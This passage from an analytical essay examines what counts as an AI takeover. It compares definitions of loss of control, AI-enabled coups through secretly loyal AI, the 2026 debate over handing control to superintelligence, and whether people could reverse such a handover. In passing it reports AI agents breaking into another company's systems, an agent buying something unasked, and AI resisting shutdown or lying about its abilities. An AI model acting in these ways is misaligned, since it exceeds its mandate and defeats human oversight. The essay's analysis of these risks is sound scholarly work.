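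Sahoo simulated these effects with a set of equations. Without intervention, human capacity fell below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Standard remedies, such as procedures for contesting decisions, delayed this to between 25 and 35 years. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not predictions based on data. A model with stronger resistance could end differently, as the equation above illustrates.

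Sahoo accepts some inefficiency in the proposed remedies. Only a supermajority could change the budgets of prevention agencies, and people would have to deliberate on certain major decisions themselves, even if AI could decide faster. Some of this has precedent, since many countries already protect their courts and central banks from short-term political pressure.

Christiano gave a more direct reason for irreversibility in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Once AI systems do nearly everything, he said, almost everyone who does anything in the world, including the AI systems, would oppose going back and would be powerful enough to prevent it.

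80,000 Hours mentions the more hopeful possibility that advanced AI will help people solve the problem. The flood agency could use AI to train new engineers and to explain the weaknesses of its own budget. People's capacity to correct mistakes might then grow faster than dependence reduced it. But somebody would have to ask for that help and pay for it, and policy myopia makes this less likely. The sixth premise has the least evidence because no society has yet reached the condition it describes.

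### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much influence people and AI each have over the economy, culture and politics, so that governments could notice a decline in human influence in time to act. The available figures cover only parts of this. Labour's share of income measures what workers receive but not their power to make decisions. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations was about harm to individual users, and a society could lose control of its institutions even if few conversations showed such harm.

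In "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States with what average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups wanted. After accounting for the preferences of the other two groups, they found that average citizens' preferences had almost no measurable effect on whether the government adopted a policy. Affluent citizens and interest groups had substantial effects.

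Average and affluent citizens often wanted the same thing, so ordinary people frequently got the policies they favoured. Getting a favoured policy is different from influencing it, just as an official agreeing with a system's advice is different from yielding to it. The overlap in preferences also makes each group's separate influence hard to estimate, and critics have disputed how little influence average citizens had. If Gilens and Page are right, people had less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues' first premise might suggest. Institutions could still have served ordinary people reasonably well because they needed their work and taxes.

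Researchers could repeat this study as AI spreads, adding what AI companies want or what widely used models recommend as factors. A steady fall in the influence of all groups of citizens, including the affluent, would be evidence for the fourth premise. If the affluent kept their influence while others lost theirs, that would suggest that power was becoming concentrated among people instead. But the method is slow. Gilens and Page needed two decades of policy decisions, longer than the whole decline took in Sahoo's fastest simulations.

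## What would count as an AI takeover

Definitions of an AI takeover differ over whether an AI system has to seek power and whether people have to lose theirs for good. Suppose researchers found that every group of citizens was steadily losing influence while governments followed the advice of AI models. Some people would call this a takeover and others would not, because no AI had seized anything, even if they all agreed on the facts.

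### What the definitions require

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that can plan, that understand what power would let them do, and that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science or military strategy. His argument has six premises. The percentages are his estimates of how likely each one is if the earlier ones are true:

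1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows to the point of "permanently disempowering" nearly all of humanity (40%).
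6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying all six probabilities gives about 5%, an estimate Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in 2022. Multiplying only the first four gives about 14%. If "takeover" included any AI attempt to gain power that caused a trillion dollars in damage, even one that people later defeated, the original estimate would therefore more than double without any change in beliefs about AI.

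The fifth premise needs more support than the fact that power is useful. Most people would find a million pounds useful, for example, but few would kill for it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the premise also requires showing that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's complete disempowerment to gain power.

In a later essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith prefers the term "loss of control" to "AI takeover" because "takeover" suggests one coordinated effort. He says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or lying about its abilities. Humans lose control when this happens on such a scale that rogue AIs become "the dominant actors on the planet". This could happen even if many AIs went rogue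 separately and kept fighting one another, just as humans came to dominate other species without any human group planning it.

Policy documents give more weight to whether people can regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Under this definition, the loss need not be permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its incident-response framework on the difference between those two outcomes. Planners can prepare for a very difficult recovery, but if recovery is impossible, only prevention helps.

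The Safety Report's definition doesn't mention power-seeking, but its discussion covers only "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's efforts to oversee them. A footnote excludes "passive" loss, in which people lose control by relying too much on AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both kinds, as well as gradual changes in which AI gains economic, cultural and governmental influence. Under its definition, control is lost only if people have "no clear path to regaining control".

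*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions of loss of control and finds no agreed meaning. The broadest definition discussed is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that would include an incident in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

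To separate such mishaps from disasters, Stix and colleagues rate scenarios by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold adapted from an American assessment of national risks.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty.
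- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 had probably gone rogue in Carlsmith's sense, but they were far from dominating the planet. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the break-in would count as a deviation unless the damage was enormous.

Their review of 130 works found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict. They used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so no scenario on their chart could be both mild and permanent. The chart therefore can't show a society that stays prosperous while its people permanently lose their say in how it is run. They explicitly leave out human disempowerment as too uncertain.

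Permanent human disempowerment is central to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which defines it as the permanent loss of both "meaningful influence over civilization's long-term trajectory" and any realistic way to restore it. It does not require a hostile or power-seeking AI. People might delegate one decision after another for good reasons while keeping their formal authority.

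Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have now (H) from the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently (Q). Citizens of an occupied country may have a low H but a high Q, because they have little say today but their allies are winning the war. A rich democracy that had dismissed everyone able to run its institutions without AI might have a high H but a low Q. It would look much healthier but could be in more danger of permanent loss. Permanent loss is hard to prove because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people who have not regained influence by a certain date may still regain it later.

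| Definition | Must an AI seek power? | Must the loss be permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's 2021 argument | Yes | Yes |
| Carlsmith's later "loss of control" | Yes | Not stated |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Not in the definition, but the discussion covers only AI that undermines control | No, extremely costly recovery is enough |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* | No | No, but there must be no clear way back |
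| EU code of practice | No | No |
| Stix and colleagues | No, a malfunction is enough | Only for the strict degree |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | No | Yes |

### From powerful AI to powerless people

Much of the writing on takeover argues that AI could gain a great deal of power, but gives less attention to whether people would then lose theirs. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) examines the step from AI gaining power to people losing it. A quick argument for that step is that whenever one party gains power, another loses it, so if AI gains power, people must lose some.

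Bales, a philosopher, objects that this argument uses "power" in two senses. One is power over others, which Dahl studied and which always disempowers someone when it is illegitimate. The other is power to do things, which money and technology provide, and someone can gain it without anyone else losing anything. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients gain too. People usually expect AI to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, but this reason concerns power to do things. It doesn't follow that anyone else loses, so the argument needs further steps, which depend on which of three forms of disempowerment it is about.

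In the first form, domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A good basketball coach has power over the players without dominating them, because they consent and benefit. An AI system might seek power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. But its abilities would have to fall in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to overpower people but not so strong that it had little to gain from their work and little to fear from their anger.

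Force would also have to work better than trade. People would probably fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, so an AI that wanted human labour might do better to pay for it. These conditions apply to power that AI actually uses. Some philosophers hold that people are dominated if someone could control them at will, even if that person never does. Bales thinks domination in this weaker sense would follow fairly easily once capable AI systems ran armies and economies. Such domination resembles the capacity to steer, which a system can have without using.

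Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives, with food, shelter and relationships. It could happen outside a Goldilocks zone, because an AI could take land and energy from people who were neither useful nor a threat to it. The risk depends on how many resources the AI's goal requires. A system that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs few resources, while one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could always use more. Bales calls the second kind of goal "broadly-scoped" and leaves open whether AI systems will develop such goals. He adds that many systems that each need few resources could together strip people of theirs, as locusts strip a field.

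Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, though people might still live well. In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources, perhaps because they have weapons that make the Earth too dangerous to attack, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Here too the AI would probably need broadly scoped goals, since a system with a limited task has little reason to direct a civilisation.

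Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful. People who expect those forms typically imagine systems that are far more capable than humans and pursue unlimited goals that humans can't correct. He considers the arguments for this speculative and guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

More recent evidence is inconclusive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, though it supports continued monitoring as models become more autonomous. In February the Safety Report judged that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough to cause such a scenario. Agents can now complete much longer tasks, so that judgment is already dated. But an agent would also have to evade people's attempts to regain control, which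 is a different ability.

Bales's conclusion is convincing for cases in which AI seizes power. He sets aside cases in which the world becomes too complex for people to shape or many limited systems have a large combined effect. Gradual disempowerment would happen in these ways, so his doubts about insatiable AI are no reason to dismiss it.

### When it becomes too late

People could lose the chance to prevent a takeover long before anything visibly changes hands. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people trying to reduce the risks from AI can no longer do much about them. He describes three ways this could happen:

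- A company is about to release a dangerous superhuman system that nobody knows how to align. Others will soon be able to build the same thing, so stopping one company would not help.
- Limited AI systems spread through the economy faster than safety research advances, and economic and political pressure prevents a change of course.
- Persuasive AI tools split people into entrenched camps, which makes it impossible to discuss the danger seriously.

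In these scenarios, no AI would yet be governing anything on the day the outcome was decided. Similarly, the Merovingians did not lose their throne until 751, though by 737 Charles Martel was already secure enough to leave it empty.

Such a gap could be long under the earlier equation for lost influence, in which losses past 40% cause further losses. At the same rates, a society that had lost 45% would still have more than half of its original influence 29 years later, and would take about 80 years to reach a 90% loss. Its elections and courts might seem to work normally for decades.

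However, in the same equation, "no return" depends on how hard people try to recover. If this society raised its repair rate from 5% to 6%, the threshold would rise from 40% to 50% and the society would recover. Kokotajlo accepts that influence may fade over several years rather than disappear in one day. The point of no return is therefore better understood as a period, and people may recognise it only afterwards.

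Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem". The Institute for Security and Technology also expects it to emerge gradually. Its report, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, grades loss of control by level, and at level five corrective measures no longer work. Grading like this could give people earlier warning than a definition that applies only once recovery is impossible.

### An AI system, a small group or nobody

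Carlsmith and Bales are mainly concerned with AI systems that take power for themselves. But people could also use obedient AI to take it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and co-authors at a research organisation, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. AI that surpassed top human experts could remove this obstacle in three ways:

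- **Singular loyalty.** A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader above the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** AI systems appear to serve the public but covertly serve one person. A chief executive could have an AI workforce build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on until some of them ran military robots.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into a state's armed forces.

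Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Researchers have also built experimental models with behaviour that stays hidden until a particular signal triggers it, so an AI with a secret loyalty is technically conceivable. The full scenarios require AI far more capable than today's, and some also require armies to rely on it. Among other safeguards, Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

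The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks the fear of runaway machines distracts from the danger of a human elite made powerful by AI. He retells a television story in which a superintelligent yogurt gradually takes over the United States, and suggests seeing the yogurt as this elite rather than as AI, as most viewers would. Such an elite would no longer depend on everyone else's work, so it would have less reason to keep democratic institutions. Carvalho describes this outcome as unlikely but extreme.

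It may be hard to tell whether a ruler controls the AI or the AI controls the ruler. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who puts an AI general in charge of the army. If the general invades a neighbour because the dictator intended it to, the dictator holds the power. If the general refuses to give the army back when asked, it has gone rogue. The two situations could look the same until somebody asks for the army back. Forethought likewise warns that plotters might unknowingly use misaligned AI, which could help them win and later remove them. Japan's shoguns similarly took power from the emperors and then lost it to their own regents.

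People could also lose their influence over society without anyone gaining the ability to set its goals and reach them. This could happen if companies, banks and ministries all followed advice from AI systems that were mainly responding to each other's advice.

People disagree about whether this last case deserves the word "takeover". In ordinary language, a takeover needs someone who takes over. Keeping that meaning is useful in practice because an opponent that adapts to resistance calls for different defences from a process that doesn't. In his 2021 report, for example, Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A looser meaning could also cover far too much, such as the way the English language changes without anyone directing it.

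On the other hand, a citizen whose vote has no effect is no better off if nobody planned it. Counting only cases where someone or something takes control could also lead people to overlook harm that nobody intended, like the bank run caused by a forecast. A society can overthrow a dictator and perhaps switch off a rogue system, but it has nobody to overthrow when the problem is how thousands of organisations react to each other.

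These arguments support distinguishing "takeover" from "disempowerment". "Takeover" is clearest when practical control passes to people or AI systems that act to gain or keep it, including rogue AIs that don't cooperate with each other. "Disempowerment" describes people's loss of control, whether or not anyone else gains it. If an economy slipped out of everyone's control, that would be disempowerment but not a takeover. It might still be worse than a coup that failed after a year if nobody could reverse the loss.

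### Six cases

Which of the following cases count as an AI takeover depends heavily on the definition. In the fourth, the head of an AI company has used loyal AI systems to seize a country. In the fifth, companies and government agencies run on AI that pursues only ordinary business and administrative targets.

| Case | Who directs? | How wide is the scope? | Can people contest it? | Can they reverse it? |
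|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program schedules shifts | The employer | One workplace | Yes, through managers or a union | Yes, within days |
| A minister signs whatever a system drafts | Whoever configures the system, or nobody | One ministry | Yes, in parliament, the courts and the press | Yes, by replacing the minister or the system |
| One model advises every central bank | Usually nobody, though its developer could | Interest rates worldwide | With difficulty, since no bank offers an independent comparison | Yes, if the banks keep staff who can work without it |
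| A company head rules through loyal AI | The company head | A country, perhaps more | Hardly, if AI has replaced the police and army | Perhaps only with outside help |
| An economy runs on automatic | Nobody | A whole society | On paper, but votes and strikes have little effect | Uncertain, and harder each year |
| An AI takes infrastructure by force | The AI | A region or the world | Only by fighting it or cutting it off | At great cost, or not at all |

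Four of the definitions would classify these cases as follows:

| Case | Carlsmith's "loss of control" | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Stix and colleagues | Sienicki and Sienicki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift scheduling | No | No | No | No |
| Minister | No | No | Only if a major failure is hard to contain | No, while voters can change the government |
| Central banks | No | No, this would be passive loss | Only if a major failure is hard to contain | No, while the banks can go back |
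| Company head | No, the AI does what its user intends | No, somebody controls the AI | Probably not | Unclear |
| Automatic economy | No | Outside its focus, as passive loss | Left out | Yes, if permanent |
| Force | Yes, if the AI comes to dominate the world | Yes | Yes | Only if permanent |

All four definitions can count the seizure by force as a takeover, though two add conditions. None of them clearly covers the case of the company head, which nearly everyone would call a takeover. Three depend on whether people can control the AI, and in this case one person can. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition depends on whether humanity keeps its influence, but doesn't specify how that influence has to be shared among people. A government that prepared only for loss of control as the Safety Report defines it could therefore overlook a coup carried out with obedient AI.

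Only Sienicki and Sienicki clearly include the automatic economy, although *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* would probably do so too if people had no clear way to reverse it. In Bales's terms it would be disenfranchisement without a takeover. People might still be able to vote, own property and live comfortably, so measures of damage or violence would show very little.

The central banks are the hardest case to judge from outside. Each bank's committee could reject the model's advice at its next meeting, so the arrangement looks easy to reverse. But if investors everywhere expected banks to follow the model, a bank that chose a different interest rate might see its currency fall, and its committee could take the fall as proof that the model was right. If this happened often enough, the banks could become afraid to disagree, even though the model had no aim and nobody had forbidden them to.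 A useful test would be for a bank to set rates for a year using only its own economists. If it no longer had enough economists to try, it would have little practical ability to reject the model's advice.

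## Handing over control willingly, and whether it could be taken back

The central banks in that example would have come to depend on a model without anyone deciding that they should. In late 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued about whether humanity should deliberately give AI control over society's major decisions, which they called a handover. Most of them were thinking of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

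### The dispute of October to December 2026

In October, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published the essay "Against Against Handover". As Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, Alexander separates two ideas that critics tend to confuse. Successionists want AI to replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense. Handoverists put human interests first, but think putting aligned AI in control may serve them best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

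He treats government as a service. People want certain things from it, such as safety and good laws, and he thinks it makes sense to use AI if it can provide them better than politicians do. He describes five versions of a handover, with names like "President Claude" and "Parliament of Angels". In the most radical, called "God", people would first become convinced that a godlike AI was fully aligned. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as saying that he would then "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

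That version depends on first carrying out the check, which Teslo doubts anyone could ever do. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 model give one reason for doubt, because the model's good behaviour in training did not reveal what it had learned to pursue.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked the idea of a handover in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. He said the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls companies and governments, and that he despised this "silent consensus". He said people shared it because they thought such a future inevitable, whether or not they thought it good.

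Ball's main evidence was the job market. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that if believers in the consensus had been told five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. He said he could be proved wrong if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, in which case "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

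Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, published her criticism on 11 November. She describes someone at a large AI company who told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed. Even if the AI were benevolent, she wrote, it would be unclear what was left of democracy and at what point most people could agree to the arrangement. Parekh reports her rough estimate, based on conversations, that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them, hold some form of this person's view.

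On 25 November the argument became a public dispute between companies. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that many Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that many of them thought it should. Her sources, who were familiar with the company's internal discussions, compared the idea to self-driving cars. They argued that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people have good reason to drive less. Likewise, if AI could prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control might be irrational or even unethical.

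Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei argued that people would want to leave decisions to AI when lives or safety are at stake. But he also expects "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even though people might make worse decisions. A company slide from several years ago, revealed during a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

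Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". He wrote that society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination to become more efficient or more secure. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) explains that Amodei accused the Axios report of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it do a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they talked about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

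Amodei's distinction is real, since a system that designs a drug from start to finish doesn't rule anybody. But much of government consists of tasks too. The council in Porto Alegre passed a law that ChatGPT had drafted, and an AI agent could decide a benefit claim or shortlist sites for a school. If AI did every such task, it would be doing most of the governing, although nobody had agreed to be governed by it. Amodei names points where automation should slow or stop, such as severe job losses or AI developing its own successors without adequate human supervision. He would need a similar limit for public decisions.

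Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference in November. He and the company's president, Greg Brockman, then published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They argued that alignment would not be enough, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future.

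*People must remain in control of the future* proposed that AI companies agree on two principles. Companies would set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

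Whether Downes is right depends on who decides when a limit moves and how they measure it. He notes that the proposal refers to a metric called perplexity, which is normally e raised to the power of the average error score that developers use in training. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of 0.25, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity doesn't measure how many people act on a model's output, so two models with the same perplexity could have very different amounts of practical control.

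Commentators disagreed about Amodei's denial. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He traced the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval. The next day, Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that one could reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit. Parekh cites one of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, as expecting a "handoff".

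Mowshowitz's main complaint, which he applies to every company, is that most AI leaders know people don't want a handover but "do not have a better solution." One example he gives is the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to keep control by using aligned AI to monitor other AI and stay ahead of any that is misaligned. Barak concedes this would fail at the current rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak has no good way to cap that rate. The only plan Mowshowitz considers better than a handover is "to not build superintelligent AIs in the first place".

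His own plan has a similar weakness, because it also needs rival companies and governments to agree on a limit and keep to it. A fixed ban might be easier to check than a changing limit, but the competitive pressure to break it would be at least as strong. Mowshowitz is probably right that nobody has published a convincing plan for keeping control of superintelligence, but that doesn't show that a handover would work.

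### Whether a transfer by consent is a takeover

A takeover, as distinct from disempowerment, requires someone or something that acts to gain or keep control. If people freely gave control to an AI, that would not be a takeover at first. It could become one later if people voted to end the arrangement and the AI prevented them.

In March 1933 the German parliament gave up power in a similar way, voting 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The vote was hardly free, since Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding and stormtroopers stood inside the building. The law was due to expire after four years. By then the government had banned every party except the Nazis, so most of the people who might have wanted to take the power back could no longer vote to do so. A parliament of Nazis and their guests renewed the law in 1937.

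### Why a kindly master is still a master

Suppose instead that the AI would never resist, because it is kind and nobody ever has reason to complain. The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives a reason to object even then. Pettit considers an enslaved man whose kind master never interferes with his choices. He argues that the man is still not free, because the master could change his mind at any time, so the man has to watch the master's moods and stay in his favour.

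Pettit calls this domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices and the other has no control over how it does so. A kind party is less likely to interfere, but it still has the ability to. Bales's weaker sense of "domination" is based on the same idea.

In Pettit's account, one person can interfere with another without dominating them. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he imagines someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard, on condition that the friend returns it only at 24 hours' notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over tonight, the friend is interfering, but on terms that the drinker set and can end. Pettit thinks a government can likewise restrict its citizens without dominating them if they share control over what it does.

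Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applied this argument to AI in "Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master" (2023). He grants that a superintelligence might be entirely benevolent, but argues that it could still override any human choice and nobody could stop it, so people would live as they liked only with its permission. He compares people in this position to pets, which may be comfortable and well loved but have no say in how they live. Some people in the industry use the same comparison, and Mills reports that Elon Musk expects humans to become "like pet Labradors".

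If Sparrow is right, solving alignment would not answer the objection, because alignment only makes the master kind.

Defenders of a handover can reply that results matter more than who is in charge. Someone dying of a disease that only a ruling AI could cure might reasonably care more about the cure. The philosopher Richard Arneson argued in "Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just" (2004) that people have no basic right to a share of political power, and that the best political system is the one with the best results. Other critics of Pettit say that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On this view, a man whose master was certain never to interfere would lose little by being in his power. But the man can't be certain of that, and neither could people living under a superintelligence they didn't understand.

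A better reply considers both the results and whether people gave consent that they can withdraw. A patient under general anaesthetic is completely in the surgeon's power, but nobody would call her a slave. She agreed to the operation, it will end, and a court could punish the surgeon for abusing that power.

Governments have made arrangements similar to Pettit's cupboard key to get better results. In May 1997 British ministers gave the Bank of England the job of setting interest rates, which politicians had often used to win elections. The Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury take the decision back in extreme economic circumstances, but its order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it.

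Pettit would have little reason to object to a handover if people really could take control back. If they couldn't, defenders of the handover would have only the argument from results, and would have to persuade people to risk everything on the AI continuing to treat them well. Much of the philosophical dispute therefore depends on whether people could revoke the AI's control in practice.

### Whose consent would count

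A company's board could vote to hand its research over to AI. If the AI then became powerful enough to direct society, nobody outside the company would have agreed to it. For them it would be a takeover by the company or its AI, even if the board had acted willingly. A national referendum would likewise leave out people in other countries. Williams also describes a handover as "extremely unpopular" with the general public.

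One objection is that most people have no control to hand over. A reader replying to an article in Forethought's newsletter distinguishes control over one's own life from control over the biggest questions in society, and says that the vast majority of people already lack the second. This is largely true of individuals, and Gilens and Page's findings suggest it may also be true of average citizens as a group. But citizens with little influence on policy can still remove a government, and they might lose that power in a handover.

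Almost everyone who lived under absolute rule in Denmark was born too late to consent to it. In October 1660, after a disastrous war with Sweden, the country's nobles, clergy and townsmen made the crown hereditary and let King Frederick III write a new constitution. He had closed the gates of Copenhagen, which put pressure on the nobles, and the peasants had no representatives. A law of 1665 then gave him absolute power, which his successors kept until 1848.

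In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson used mortality tables to calculate that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. A handover to AI could likewise lapse unless each generation renewed it. But people who had grown up with an AI government, and had learned about politics mainly from AI, might renew it because they could not imagine an alternative. Lukes's argument that satisfied people can still be subject to power would apply to them.

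The AI's values might also change. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think about moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. That would keep today's moral mistakes from becoming permanent. But people would be consenting to values nobody yet knows, so the right to withdraw would be even more important.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people can't use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that was supposed to justify it. By the same reasoning, a generation could lend control to AI, but could not appeal to self-government to justify giving it up permanently.

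### What taking control back would require

A right to overrule AI works only if people can notice a problem, judge what is wrong, run things without the system, agree to act and then enforce the decision. If each step had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole sequence would succeed about 33% of the time.

People can take many years to notice that a system they rely on is making mistakes. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, after the accounting system Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Many of these shortfalls did not exist. The Post Office told some of the accused that nobody else had reported problems, and courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. In 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls,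 and Parliament overturned the convictions in 2024. Horizon made fairly crude arithmetic mistakes that people could check against cash and receipts, while a poor decision about where to build hospitals would leave much less evidence.

Once people suspect a problem, they have to judge it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that in five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. AI itself may help people judge such problems. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which people answered questions about stories they had not read. When two language models argued for opposite answers and quoted the story, people chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. But each question had a right answer in the text, and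 one of the models always argued for it. If every available model made the same mistake about a budget, that mistake might never come up in a debate between them.

There is direct evidence that people can lose the skill to work without AI. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the large bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

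The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. But the trial was not randomised, and the clinics did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, lower than before the AI was introduced, which suggests that the patients or working conditions also differed. The study is a reason to test for skill loss elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

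Keeping people in an advisory role might not preserve their skills. A town planner who only chooses between an AI's finished plans gets no practice making one. As long as the plans were good, nobody would notice the loss, and paying people to draw up their own would look wasteful. If 5% of the people who could do a job without AI retired or lost the skill each year, and nobody replaced them, their number would halve in less than 14 years.

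People can relearn a lost skill if someone still teaches it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to have made it obsolete. It resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites.

Large outages show that suddenly losing a system can do lasting damage even when the cause is quickly reversed. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parekh describes a series of outages in November 2026, as AI found faults in software faster than people could fix them.

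In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya disabled the shipping company Maersk's computers around the world. Maersk's chairman later said that staff handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand while technicians rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The company lost up to $300 million, but it kept operating because its employees knew how to book and move containers without the system. A company that had replaced those employees with AI agents could not have done this.

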